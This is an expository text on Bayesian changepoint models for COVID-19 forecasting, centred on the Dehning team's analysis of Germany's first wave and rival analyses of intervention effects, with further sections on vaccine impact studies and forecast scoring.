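When the model predicts 5,000 cases, the width is 71 if σ is 1 and 707 if σ is 10. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, which limits the influence of days with unusual counts. A count five widths from the prediction has about 1/140 of the peak density, compared with 1/270,000 under a normal distribution. Once the parameters are set, the SIR equations produce a single epidemic curve, so all the randomness is in the reporting. The model therefore has none of the process noise described in the previous section, and its forecast intervals are likely to be too narrow.

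### Priors and estimates

The table compares what the team assumed with what the model estimated from the data to 21 April.

| Unknown | Prior centre (95% range) | Estimate (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First changepoint | 9 March (3 to 15 March) | 7 March (3 to 10 March) |
| Second changepoint | 16 March (14 to 18 March) | 16 March (14 to 18 March) |
| Third changepoint | 23 March (21 to 25 March) | 24 March (21 to 26 March) |
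| Initial spreading rate λ₀ | 0.40 (0.15 to 1.07) | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.51) |
| λ₁ | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.53) | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| λ₂ | 0.125 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.20) |
| λ₃ | 0.063 (0.02 to 0.17) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) |
| Recovery rate μ | 0.125 (0.08 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.18) |
| Reporting delay *D* | 8 days (5.4 to 11.8) | 11.4 days |

The priors for the changepoint dates are normal distributions with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 days. The priors for the spreading rates are centered on each set of measures cutting spreading by about half, but they are broad. Under these priors, the probability that spreading increased after the first measures is about one in six. The estimated cuts were 42%, 40% and 40%.

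The data considerably narrowed the ranges for the spreading rates, but the credible intervals for the recovery rate and the second and third changepoint dates are nearly the same as those of the priors.

The dates are hard to estimate separately from the reporting delay. If the outbreak and all three changes had happened one day earlier and reports had taken one day longer, the predicted case counts would be the same. The counts therefore show only when each change appeared in the reported cases, which was around 18 March, 27 March and 4 April. Subtracting a delay of 11.4 days gives the dates in the table. Subtracting 8 days, the centre of the delay prior, would give about 10, 19 and 27 March.

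The answer has to come from the priors, and those for the second and third dates are narrower than the one for the delay. Dehning and colleagues' own checks fit this explanation. When they made the delay prior four times wider, the delay's posterior widened only slightly. When they widened the date priors to 14 days, all the changepoints moved later. The close match between the changepoints and the government's measures is thus partly an assumption of the model. *Change points in the spread of COVID-19 question the effectiveness* (2020) later disputed the dates.

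The growth rates depend much less on this choice, because shifting every date by the same amount leaves the slope of each part of the curve unchanged.

### Two changes or three

Dehning and colleagues compared versions of the model by leave-one-out cross-validation. They multiplied the summed log probabilities by −2, so lower scores are better. The scores for zero, one, two and three changepoints were 927, 819, 796 and 787, with standard errors between 9 and 17. The models with zero or one changepoint clearly fit worse than those with two or three, whose scores differ by less than one standard error.

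The two-changepoint model does nearly as well because its second change lasts longer and covers part of the third. On this evidence, the slowdown in the second half of March could have been two separate changes or one long, gradual change. The main reason to favor two changes is that the government acted twice.

Other features of the model had less effect on the changepoints. In the version with data to 9 April, adding the weekly reporting pattern improved the three-changepoint model's score from 602 to 588. A variant with an explicit incubation period, during which infected people cannot yet infect others, gave consistent results for all three changes.

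### Two weeks without information

Cases are reported 11.4 days after infection. This delay combines an incubation period of five to six days, one to three days from symptoms to a test, and one to four days for the result. A change in behaviour takes about three days to reach its full size, so its full effect is visible in reported cases only after roughly two weeks.

In March, the government had to act before it could see the effect of its previous step. When the contact ban began on 23 March, the first change had been visible for about five days, but the effect of the school closures would not be visible for another four.

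The delay is more dangerous when a government lifts restrictions. Germany eased some of them on 20 April and more on 11 May. If the second easing had doubled the spreading rate overnight, from 0.09 to 0.18, daily infections would have doubled at once and then grown by 5% a day. By 22 May, when the first affected cases entered the reports, daily infections would have been 3.5 times their level before the easing. Over the same eleven days, reported cases would have kept falling, by almost 30%, because they still came from infections before the easing.

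For this reason, Dehning and colleagues advised lifting restrictions only when active cases were so few that two weeks of unnoticed growth would not threaten the health service. Heilpraxisnet's *COVID-19*, a news report from May 2020, quotes team member Michael Wilczek as saying that the effects of the April easing had only recently become visible, and that those of the May easing would take another two to three weeks to appear.

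### Running the samples forward

The sampler ran four Markov chains, each recording 4,000 sets of parameters after 1,000 tuning steps. The team made each forecast by running the SIR equations forward with every recorded set under a chosen scenario, so the forecast intervals do not reflect uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

One exercise used parameters estimated from cases between 2 and 15 March and placed an imaginary intervention on 16 March. Without social distancing, the spreading rate stayed at 0.41. Mild distancing halved it to 0.21, which was still above the recovery rate of 0.12, so infections kept growing. Strong distancing cut it to 0.04 and brought the epidemic to a plateau. Moving the strong intervention by five days in either direction changed the total number of cases more than threefold. Phasing in mild distancing over two weeks instead of one day made little difference,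 as expected for ramps centred on the same date.

Dehning and colleagues argue that estimates of earlier changes can supply the prior for a measure that has started but has not yet affected the data. Their own model based this prior on the expected halving.

### The forecast of early April

Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues released the first version of *Inferring COVID-19 spreading rates and potential change points for case number forecasts* on 2 April 2020. It used cases up to 31 March and estimated a reporting delay of 9.5 days, so the effect of the contact ban announced on 22 March would only just have begun to appear in the data.

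In the team's three forecasts, daily cases grew exponentially with one changepoint, stayed roughly constant with two, and fell exponentially with three. The team expected the decline but warned that reliable forecasts were very difficult, perhaps impossible, at that stage.

Daily counts from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, can serve as a check, although the team used data from Johns Hopkins University. On 1 April the institute counted 67,366 confirmed cases, 5,453 more than the day before, according to Dawn's *Germany reports 5,453 additional cases, another 149 deaths* (2020). By 20 April the total was 141,672, according to The Himalayan Times' *Germany's coronavirus cases rise by 1,775, deaths by 110* (2020). Dawn's *Germany's confirmed coronavirus cases rise by 2,237 to 145,694* (2020) gives the figures for 22 April, which imply a total of 143,457 on 21 April.

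The table is a rough reconstruction that extends the 1 April count using central values from the first version. The growth rate is 0.13 after one changepoint and about zero after two. For three changepoints, the spreading rate halves from 1/8 to 1/16 over three days while the recovery rate stays at 1/8. The team's own curves had wide intervals.

| Scenario | New cases on 21 April | Total by 21 April |
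|---|---|---|
| One changepoint | 73,000 | 625,000 |
| Two changepoints | 5,500 | 176,000 |
| Three changepoints | 900 | 104,000 |
| Reported by the Robert Koch Institute | 1,785 | 143,457 |

The team correctly predicted that cases would fall, but they fell more slowly than the centre of the prior for the third change implied. The prior was centred on a growth rate of about −0.06, and the later estimate was −0.03, so cases took 23 days to halve instead of 11. The prior still allowed for this slower decline, since it covered growth rates from about −0.12 to −0.01.

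The comparison is a weak test of the method. The three scenarios ranged from explosive growth to rapid decline, so almost any outcome would have fallen within that range. The team assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, so a reader could not combine them into one prediction interval.

The forecast of constant cases also depended more on the prior than on the data. In this first version, the prior for the spreading rate after the second change was centred on 0.125, the same as the recovery rate, with a 95% range from 0.08 to 0.18. The estimate was 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17), and the team noted that it still differed little from the prior. For the *Science* paper, they used a much wider prior and estimated 0.15. At that paper's growth rate of 0.02, daily cases in the two-changepoint scenario would have risen by half between 1 and 21 April.

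Two later fits show how quickly information about the third change arrived.

| Data up to | Leave-one-out score, two / three changepoints | Growth rate after the third change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 449 / 449 | Set by the prior |
| 9 April | 608 / 602 | −0.009 (−0.039 to 0.015) |
| 21 April | 796 / 787 | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.02) |

Scores in different rows cover different numbers of days, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. With data to 9 April, the model's interval for the growth rate was wide enough that, over four weeks, daily cases could fall by two-thirds or rise by 50%. With twelve more days of data, the interval implied a fall of between 43% and 75%. The later growth rate estimate of −0.03 lay inside the earlier interval.

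On 1 May, Viola Priesemann, the team's senior member, gave an interview, Bernstein Network's *We could reach well below 1000 new infections/ d* (2020), with a forecast that assumed no new changepoint. Daily cases had fallen from over 6,000 to between 1,000 and 2,000, and she expected a few hundred a day by the end of May if nothing changed. A growth rate of −0.03 gives 400 to 800 after 30 days, which agrees with her figure. However, the first restrictions had ended eleven days before the interview and any effect was only about to appear in reported cases, so the growth rate behind the forecast might already have changed.

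### What one country and one wave can show

The model comparison and the narrow interval for the final growth rate are good evidence that growth slowed in stages and then reversed.

Dehning and colleagues also conclude that all three sets of measures were necessary to stop exponential growth. This conclusion needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that cases were still growing after the second change, but the estimated growth rate was then 0.02, so close to zero that a small error in the spreading rate could reverse its sign. It also assumes that people would not have reduced their contacts further without the ban. The estimates include voluntary changes in behaviour, as the team acknowledges, and a single national series is not enough to separate these from the effects of the rules.

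The 40% cut after the contact ban is also specific to a country where the authorities had already closed schools and cancelled large events.

For forecasting, the most serious limitation is that all three changes were reductions in the spreading rate, while the next policy changes relaxed the rules. The team could not estimate from the March data how far the rate would rise when shops and schools reopened, so they had to assume values. They considered three scenarios for the easing on 11 May. The spreading rate could double and start a second wave, rise to match the recovery rate and keep cases constant, or stay low enough for cases to keep falling.

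### In what sense the model is hierarchical

The model has several levels in a loose sense, since parameters determine infections and infections determine reports. It also shares some information between regimes through complete pooling, meaning that the recovery rate, the reporting delay and the noise level are the same throughout.

The model has no hierarchical layer for the shifts. The analysts fixed the centre and spread of each spreading rate's prior in advance, so the prior for λ₃ would still have been centred on 1/16 even if the first two sets of measures had each cut spreading by only 10%.

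A hierarchical version could draw the proportional changes from a shared distribution:

log(λᵢ/λᵢ₋₁) ~ Normal(*m*, ω²), with *m* and ω estimated

On this scale the three German changes are almost identical, at −0.54, −0.51 and −0.51. If we treat them as exact, the formula used earlier for three breaks predicts that a fourth change would cut spreading by 35% to 46%. This interval is much too narrow, because the spreading rates are uncertain and their priors already incorporated cuts of similar size. It also excludes the possibility that spreading would increase after a reopening.

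The hierarchical extension to federal states that Dehning and colleagues proposed could take this form, with *s* standing for a state:

log λ_(*i*,*s*) ~ Normal(log λᵢ, ωᵢ²)

The spread ωᵢ would show how much the response to the same measure varied within the country. Some policies began on different days in different states, which would help separate the date of a change from the reporting delay. A national average hides these differences, and the *Science* model accounts for them only by letting each change take about three days.

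According to Heilpraxisnet, the team was applying the model to other European countries in May 2020, hoping that differences in timing would reveal the effects of individual measures. The team also turned its code into a general toolbox, Priesemann Group's *Bayesian inference and forecast of COVID-19, code repository*, and later used it to study how the Euro 2020 football championship affected the spread of the virus.

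For its weekly submissions to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, the group replaced the three dated changepoints with weekly ones. The group explains in *European COVID-19 Forecast Hub [Submission Fork]* that the infection rate can change every week and that the model estimates the standard deviation of the changes. When a government imposes or lifts restrictions, the group adds a small prior for the change in that week.

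The estimated standard deviation is a hierarchical layer over time. It increases after a volatile period, which allows larger changes in future weeks. The rate can rise or fall, so the model can handle a reopening as well as a closure. Nobody has to choose the number of changepoints. However, the model lacks the long, stable regimes of the *Science* paper and behaves more like a random walk with weekly steps. The description includes no pooling between countries.

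## When a changepoint can be credited to an intervention

A conditional forecast reuses the estimated effect of a past measure, so it will be wrong if an earlier changepoint was credited to the wrong cause. Suppose an infection has a spreading rate of 0.20 a day and a recovery rate of 0.13 a day, and a government plans a contact ban like the German one of March 2020. A forecaster who credits the German ban with the whole 40% drop in the spreading rate around that time will expect the number of infected people to fall by a quarter in four weeks. If most of the drop came from people who were already avoiding each other, and the ban reduced the rate by only 10%, the number will quadruple over those four weeks.

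Other forecasts don't require identifying the cause of a changepoint. A no-new-break forecast needs only the driver's current value, and a composite forecast needs only how often and how far the driver tends to shift.

### Five premises

An analyst who credits a changepoint to an intervention relies on five premises:

1. The driver changed.
2. The analyst knows the reporting delay well enough to date the change.
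3. The date matches the intervention.
4. Nothing else that affects the driver changed at about the same time.
5. The match does not come from the model's own assumptions.

If all five hold, the intervention caused the change, and the size of the change measures its effect. Germany's first wave is a good test case because two teams studied the same weeks and disagreed about the contact ban.

### Symptom onsets against case reports

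Dehning and colleagues dated each case by the day it entered the statistics. Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany*, worked back to the day of infection. The German records gave a date of symptom onset for 72% of cases. For the rest, they estimated it with a model that let the delay from onset to report vary with the patient's age and sex, the weekday, the calendar date and the federal state.

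The next step was to remove the incubation period, which has a median of 5.1 days but exceeds 11.5 days in 2.5% of people. The team used *back-projection*, which looks for the curve of daily infections that would produce the observed curve of onsets. They then fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of daily infections *Y*ₜ:

log *Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + Σₖ γₖ · max(0, *t* − τₖ) + εₜ

The slope changes by γₖ at each changepoint τₖ. This method is not Bayesian and uses no information about when the government acted. The table compares its growth rates with those of the Bayesian model.

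| From symptom onsets | Daily growth rate | From reported cases | Daily growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 5 March | 0.28 | Until 7 March | 0.30 |
| 5 to 10 March | 0.10 | 7 to 16 March | 0.12 |
| 10 to 27 March | −0.02 | 16 to 24 March | 0.02 |
| 27 March to 21 April | −0.06 | From 24 March | −0.03 |

Both analyses show growth slowing in stages, so the first premise is well supported, but the teams disagree about the dates. In the onset data, infections turned from growth to decline between 9 and 13 March, when the authorities had restricted little more than large events. A separate analysis of individual case records from Bavaria put the turn at 12 March. Küchenhoff and colleagues therefore found no support for the claim that the contact ban was necessary to stop the growth. However, the decline became steeper around 27 March, which they associate with the school and shop closures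 and the contact ban together.

### Falling infections with a reproduction number above 1

Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues, in *Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks*, replied in September 2020 that infections can fall for a while even if the reproduction number *R* stays above 1. In an SIR model, early in an epidemic, daily infections equal the spreading rate λ times the number of infected people. With a recovery rate μ, the growth rate of daily infections is

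(λ − μ) + (1/λ) · dλ/d*t*

The first term is positive whenever *R* is above 1. The second is negative while the spreading rate is falling, and it outweighs the first if the rate falls fast enough.

The team simulated a drop in *R* from 3 to 1.15. An overnight drop cuts daily infections by 62%. If people stay infectious for eight days on average, infections then grow again by about 2% a day and take seven weeks to return to their old peak. Infections also fell temporarily when the team spread the drop over nine days. A common estimate of *R*, which divides recent cases by those of four days earlier, was below 1 for a time in this simulation, although the true *R* never went below 1.15.

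The published German model behaves the same way. With its central estimates, daily infections peak on 16 March, fall by about a quarter in three days and then rise slowly until the change on 24 March. Daily infections can therefore peak before the contact ban even if *R* stays above 1 until the ban.

But a single sudden drop in the spreading rate lowers infections only while the rate is falling, and the decline that Küchenhoff and colleagues found lasted 17 days before it steepened. Whether *R* was below 1 during those days depends on how long people stay infectious. The table uses their daily growth factors (1.32, 1.10 and 0.98) as reported, under three assumptions.

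| Assumption | *R* falls below 1 on | Measures already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone infects others exactly four days after infection | 13 March | Limits on large events |
| SIR model, infectious for four days on average | 17 March | Also school and shop closures |
| SIR model, infectious for eight days on average | 22 March | Also school and shop closures |

In every row *R* falls below 1 before the contact ban of 23 March, which favours Küchenhoff and colleagues. But in the last row the margin is one day, far less than the error in the infection curve, and eight days was the centre of the German model's prior. So the teams could agree on the number of infections each day and still disagree about which measures brought *R* below 1.

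Küchenhoff and colleagues object that an SIR model without age groups, an incubation period or a changing delay may be too simple to settle such questions. In the reply, the SIR method recovered the true *R* from simulated data, but the team had generated those data with the same SIR equations, so this shows only that the method works if the equations are right.

The team also refitted their model to symptom onsets. Models with three changepoints again scored better than models with fewer, but the first drop in the growth rate was larger than before and the other two were smaller. The growth rate reached zero or slightly less after the second changepoint and became clearly negative only after the third. On these estimates, exponential growth had stopped by the time schools and shops closed, and the third change turned a plateau into a decline. This conclusion is weaker than the original claim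 that the full set of measures was necessary to stop exponential growth. Küchenhoff and colleagues cite the refit as evidence that *R* fell earlier than the first analysis had found.

### The delay and the share of infections detected

Much of the disagreement comes from the second premise. The original German model uses a single reporting delay for the whole period, but Dehning and colleagues found that the time from symptom onset to report shortened between late February and early April. Half of the people who fell ill in the week of 9 March appeared in the reports within five days, and 80% within nine.

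If the delay was longer in early March than later, a model with a fixed delay will date the early changes too late. The estimated delay of 11.4 days puts the second German changepoint on 16 March, the day the schools closed. If the delay had been three days longer at that stage, the changepoint would fall on 13 March, before the closures and close to the turn in the onset data.

A shrinking delay also distorts the curve of reported cases. If the delay shortens by one day over a ten-day period, the reports from those ten days cover eleven days of infections, so daily counts are 10% too high until the delay stops shrinking. As a result, reported cases can keep rising after infections have levelled off.

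Symptom onset dates avoid part of this problem, but in the data for the refit about 40% of them were missing and had to be estimated statistically. The refit treated the completed curve as exact, so its credible intervals are too narrow, as the team acknowledge. Küchenhoff and colleagues similarly warn that their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from the missing dates and the back-projection.

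Neither source counts undetected infections. Küchenhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the detected share halved between 2 March and 12 April. If that decline was linear, the share fell by 23% between 10 and 27 March. Recorded infections fell by 29% over the same period, so true infections would have fallen by only 8%. After this correction, rapid growth still ends around 10 March, but most of the decline before 27 March disappears.

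The number of tests also more than doubled each week until the week of 16 March, then stayed between 340,000 and 430,000 a week. Dehning and colleagues infer that this expansion probably affected the earliest data but had little effect on the second and third changepoints. Two-thirds of the positive tests in the week of 16 March came from people who had fallen ill a week earlier, so the high level of testing already covered the peak in symptom onsets.

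### What a one-day prior decides

The third premise is that two dates match. A match is evidence only if the estimated date could have been different. The priors on the second and third German changepoints had standard deviations of one day, so the estimates were unlikely to fall far from the dates assumed in the priors.

If all three changes happened three days earlier than published and the reporting delay was three days longer, the predicted case counts would be the same. But the priors make this version more than 10,000 times less plausible. Moving only the second changepoint, from 16 to 10 March, lowers its prior density by a factor of about 66 million.

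Dehning and colleagues reran the model with wider priors and describe the results as consistent. This supports the estimated growth rates but is weaker evidence for the changepoint dates, because the case counts cannot separate the dates from the delay. With loose priors on the dates, the estimated dates depend on the prior for the delay instead. These checks support a slowdown in stages but do not independently confirm that the stages began with the government's measures.

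A narrow prior around a known intervention date can still be right for forecasting. Jacobs and Chen (2026) note in *Pi-Change* that detection methods typically ignore such outside information, and they offer an algorithm that adds prior information on the dates of several changepoints. But an analyst who uses the intervention date to place the changepoint cannot then use the changepoint's location as evidence that the intervention caused it. One check is to refit the model with priors centred on dates when nothing happened. If the estimated changepoints match those dates equally well, the original match is not evidence of a cause.

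The fifth premise also covers the shape of the change. Dehning and colleagues did not test a steady drift in the spreading rate because they could think of no plausible mechanism for one. Küchenhoff and colleagues call changepoints inherently problematic because people do not change their behaviour abruptly. They advise reading changepoints alongside the epidemic curve. If Germans cut their contacts a little every day from early March, both methods would still report a few separate changes, and some would probably fall near one of the many official announcements that month.

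### What else changed in March

A correctly dated change can still have a cause other than the intervention. On 11 March, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the head of the Robert Koch Institute asked people to keep their distance. News from Bergamo in northern Italy was alarming, and many employees had started to work from home. Küchenhoff and colleagues list these, along with the limits on large events, as possible reasons for the turn. They consider it impossible to separate the effects of individual measures.

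They think season and testing are less likely explanations for the epidemic's course as a whole, because infections rose again in autumn 2020, when testing capacity was high and the weather was still fairly warm. The changepoint for infections among people over 80 came only on 25 March, about two weeks after the national one. Many of the restrictions applied to younger people, so one would expect them to affect the oldest indirectly and later. But younger travellers had also brought the virus into the country, and outbreaks in care homes followed their own course, so the delay has other explanations too.

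The two teams' views on causation are closer than their dispute suggests. Küchenhoff and colleagues call the link between their changepoints and the measures an association. Dehning and colleagues write that their method selects the most plausible of several causal explanations without proving it. They add that strict proof would require repeating the pandemic with different interventions.

Lockdowns in other countries come closest to such a repetition. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* examines 19 European countries that imposed lockdowns in spring 2020. *R* was significantly above 1 before the lockdown in 15 of them and significantly below 1 only in Germany and Denmark, so Germany may be a poor guide to lockdowns elsewhere. However, because the estimates are smoothed, *R* may have fallen below 1 before the lockdown in countries such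 as Austria and Switzerland, where the estimate crossed 1 very soon afterward.

Whether lockdown caused the decline in Britain is also disputed. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) reconstructed infections from deaths with as few assumptions as possible and found that fatal infections were probably falling before the lockdown of 24 March. As in Germany, falling infections alone do not show whether *R* was already below 1.

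### Telling measures apart in 11 countries

Pooling countries could help with the fourth premise, because a rival cause in one country may be absent in another. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, fitted a hierarchical model to deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. *R* could change only on the dates of five kinds of measure: encouraging social distancing, isolating cases, closing schools, banning public events and lockdown. Each measure had the same proportional effect in every country, but the last one introduced in each country also had a country-specific effect, which was partially pooled.

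Flaxman and colleagues estimated from their model that lockdown cut *R* by 81% (95% credible interval 75% to 87%). They acknowledged that the other measures came too close together to estimate their effects separately.

Critics reran the published code and replied in *Nature* later that year. They concentrated on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Sweden's last measure was a ban on public events, and its estimated effect was a 71% cut in *R*. In the other ten countries, the estimated effect of the same kind of ban averaged less than 2%. When the critics removed the special term for the last measure, the model no longer fitted the Swedish deaths.

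The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. This was realistic, because analysts could classify the last measure as an events ban, a school closure or advice on distancing. Sweden banned gatherings of over 500 people on 12 March and of over 50 on 29 March, and it moved older students to online teaching while younger children stayed in school. Under each classification, the model attributed most of the reduction in transmission to the last measure. The critics agreed that the measures together had reduced transmission, but concluded that the data could not show how much each one, including lockdown, had contributed.

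To predict what happens when a lockdown ends, a forecaster needs to know how much each measure reduced *R*. The same average fall in *R*, from 3.8 to 0.66, can be divided among the measures in ways that give opposite forecasts. If lockdown accounts for an 81% cut, lifting it alone returns *R* to about 3.5 and infections grow rapidly. If all five measures contributed equally, each cut *R* by 30%, and lifting the lockdown raises it only to 0.94, so infections continue to fall.

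The critics also argued that the special term makes the model unsuitable for forecasting, because nobody knows during an epidemic whether the newest measure will be the last.

Flaxman and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. When they gave lockdown a fully independent effect in each country, the effects remained large in all of them, so the result did not depend on a few countries. But this test cannot separate lockdown from measures that began a few days earlier in the same country, and it does not apply to Sweden, which had no lockdown.

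Later waves supplied some of the missing variation because governments lifted and reimposed measures at different times. In January 2021, the statistics blog post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* quoted Flaxman as saying that after so many second and third lockdowns the effects were visible to the naked eye, with Ireland as an example. Repeated lockdowns are better evidence than one, but a government that locks down when cases surge may do so just as frightened people start staying home.

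Another response is to leave the intervention dates out of the model. *Estimating the course of the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany* adapts the 11-country model so that *R* follows a smooth curve instead of jumping on the dates of measures. Any match between a change in *R* and a measure then comes from the data rather than being built into the model, but smoothing blurs the date of a sudden change.

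### A vaccine with the date left open

The series are longer and the effect is slower for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and more invasive infections. In *Bayesian Model Averaging with Change Points to Assess the Impact of Vaccination* (2017), Kürüm, Warren and colleagues studied monthly hospital admissions of children under five in the United States, Brazil and Chile. The usual method compares admissions before and after the vaccine's introduction. Because the date is fixed in advance, researchers can mistakenly attribute to the vaccine a decline that had already begun.

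Kürüm and colleagues let the date vary. For expected admissions μₜ, they used models of the form

log μₜ = log *N*ₜ + *s*(*t*) + *x*ₜβ + α · *g*(*t*, τ)

where *N*ₜ is the number of admissions for all other causes, *s*(*t*) a smooth trend and *x*ₜ a set of influences such as the season and the severity of influenza. The function *g* is either a step at date τ or a gradual change that starts there, and a third version has no changepoint. The team fitted every combination of shape, date and influences, then averaged the results by posterior probability. They excluded changepoints in the first and last six months.

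To estimate what would have happened without the vaccine, the method multiplies α by the posterior probability that the change came before the vaccine or not at all. Suppose admissions fell by 20%, with a 50% probability that the fall began after the vaccine. The method then credits the vaccine with a reduction of about 11%. Uncertainty about the date reduces the credit, so the analyst doesn't have to credit the vaccine with either the whole fall or none of it.

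Invasive disease in American children fell by 36% to 43% within two years, and the probability that a change followed the vaccine was 0.999. Pneumonia from all causes was harder to judge, because doctors rarely identify the germ. Among children under one, it fell by an estimated 14% in the United States and 9% in both Brazil and Chile. However, the probability of a decline after the vaccine was 0.998 in Chile and only 0.498 in Brazil. A forecaster who used the 9% estimates without these probabilities would treat the evidence from the two countries as equally strong.

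As an outside check, randomised trials suggest that the vaccines prevent between 0.1% and 10.8% of pneumonia admissions in children under two. The changepoint estimates are much closer to the trial results than those of some earlier before-and-after studies, which reported declines of around 40%.

The team also tested the method on 100 simulated series without any vaccine effect, and it found a false change in 31 of them. Even if a real effect always produced a changepoint, finding one would therefore raise the probability of an effect from 50% to only 76%. A changepoint near the expected date can be much stronger evidence. If false changes are spread evenly and only a fifth of the possible dates would count as a match, about 6% of series without an effect would produce a matching changepoint. A match would then raise the probability to 94%. This extra evidence is lost with a one-day prior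 on the date. For small effects, the window of matching dates has to be wide, because the estimated date was up to a year away from the true one.

For the fourth premise, the team accounted for known rival causes by including fixed changepoints in the Brazilian model for a health programme that started in 2006 and a hospital reform in 2008. To check for unknown rival causes, they used *control outcomes*, illnesses that the vaccine should not affect. As expected, rotavirus infections in the United States did not fall right after the pneumococcal vaccine was introduced, but they did fall among infants after 2006, when a rotavirus vaccine was introduced.

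Admissions for urinary infections fell among American children under two after 2000, although a pneumococcal vaccine cannot plausibly prevent these infections. Brazilian infants showed no such fall. Something else evidently changed in how American parents used hospitals or how staff recorded diagnoses, and it may have lowered pneumonia admissions as well. If urinary admissions had fallen by 5% for reasons that also applied to pneumonia, correcting for them would reduce the 14% fall in pneumonia admissions to 9.5%. This correction depends on the assumption that both illnesses share the same outside influences, and Kürüm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen control can mislead.

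### Forecasting with a disputed effect

A well-supported effect may still not carry over to the next intervention. Küchenhoff and colleagues point out that a measure's impact depends on compliance, which can change. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) describes first-wave estimates as outdated for later waves. One reason is that many people had permanently changed their behaviour, so there were fewer contacts left for a new ban to prevent.

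If the cause of a changepoint is in dispute, the forecaster can draw one of the possible effects for each simulated path, according to its probability. In the example of the planned contact ban, suppose there is a 60% chance that the ban cuts spreading by 40% and a 40% chance that it cuts it by 10%. The simulation then gives a 60% chance that the number of infected people falls by a quarter in four weeks and a 40% chance that it quadruples. A forecast based on the average cut of 28% has the number growing by about half, which neither effect would produce.

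## How to score forecasts when the regime may change

A forecaster who widens an interval to allow for a disputed effect or a new break needs to know whether it was wide enough. Analysts test this in several ways, which differ in how much the outcome could have influenced the model's fit or the choice of model. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Information that a real forecaster would not have had |
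|---|---|
| Fit to the same data | The outcomes themselves |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | Observations after each outcome |
| Replaying history with revised data | Later corrections to the data, and hindsight in choosing the model |
| Replaying history with the data available at the time | Hindsight in choosing the model |
| Forecasts registered in advance | None |

### From fitting the past to predicting the future

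Each added changepoint lets a model follow past data more closely, so judging models by their fit to that data tends to favour those with many changepoints. A good fit does not guarantee good forecasts, as Rossi points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), a survey of how economists evaluate forecasts.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, if the omitted day is the first of a new regime, the model can still learn the new growth rate from the days that follow. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, measured how much using later data inflates the score for yearly water levels of Lake Huron. The log probabilities summed to −88.9 with leave-one-out and −93.5 when the model was fitted only to earlier years. The gap could be much larger in a series that jumps. The scores that favoured three changepoints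 in Germany were leave-one-out scores, so they compare how well the models describe past data.

To replay history, the analyst fits the model to the first *i* observations, forecasts the next *M*, adds one observation and repeats. The total score is

Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ₊₁, …, *y*ᵢ₊*M* | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ)

If *M* is 1 and the replay starts before the first observation, this sum equals the log marginal likelihood. The Bayes factor of 2.7 for a break in the eight weekly counts therefore also compares two sets of one-week-ahead forecasts.

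Refitting a Bayesian model at every date is slow. Bürkner and colleagues reweight the draws from an earlier fit and refit only when a few draws carry most of the weight, which made their evaluations roughly 25 to 100 times faster. A changepoint will often require a refit because it moves the posterior away from the earlier draws.

A replay of past forecasts is still too easy if it uses revised data, because the revisions give the model more information about the latest regime than any forecaster had at the time. Statistical offices revise GDP long after first publication, and health agencies add late reports to the counts for earlier days. Economists avoid this problem by using *real-time vintages*, copies of the data as they stood on each past date.

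Using data vintages does not remove hindsight from the choice of model. Rossi retells a newsletter scam described by the econometrician Halbert White. A forecaster tells half the readers that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the readers who received the correct prediction. If the forecaster starts with 1,024 readers, one of them will have received ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks. Similarly, when an analyst tries many priors on the same history and reports the best one, its good result may be due to luck.

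Forecasts published before the outcome avoid both problems. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub archived weekly forecasts from many teams, which Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) registered the study itself in advance for *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Submission dates in an archive still need checking, because teams in the US hub submitted or updated 6% of the forecasts more than a day after the deadline. The teams stated that they were correcting coding errors and had used no newer data.

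### The measures

Suppose a forecaster has issued *N* intervals, from *l*ₜ to *u*ₜ, for outcomes *y*ₜ. Their coverage is

coverage = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*l*ₜ ≤ *y*ₜ ≤ *u*ₜ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the outcome fell inside and 0 otherwise. Coverage close to the stated probability is necessary but not enough, because it takes no account of width. A forecaster who knows nothing can reach 90% by publishing an interval from zero to infinity nine times out of ten and an impossible one the tenth time.

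The *root mean squared error* measures the accuracy of single-number forecasts *ŷ*ₜ:

RMSE = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ)²]

Squared error does not evaluate a forecast's intervals, and the point forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean. In the earlier example of a possible closure, the outcome is unlikely to be near the mean whether or not the closure happens.

The *log score* uses the whole forecast distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

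log score = log *p*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

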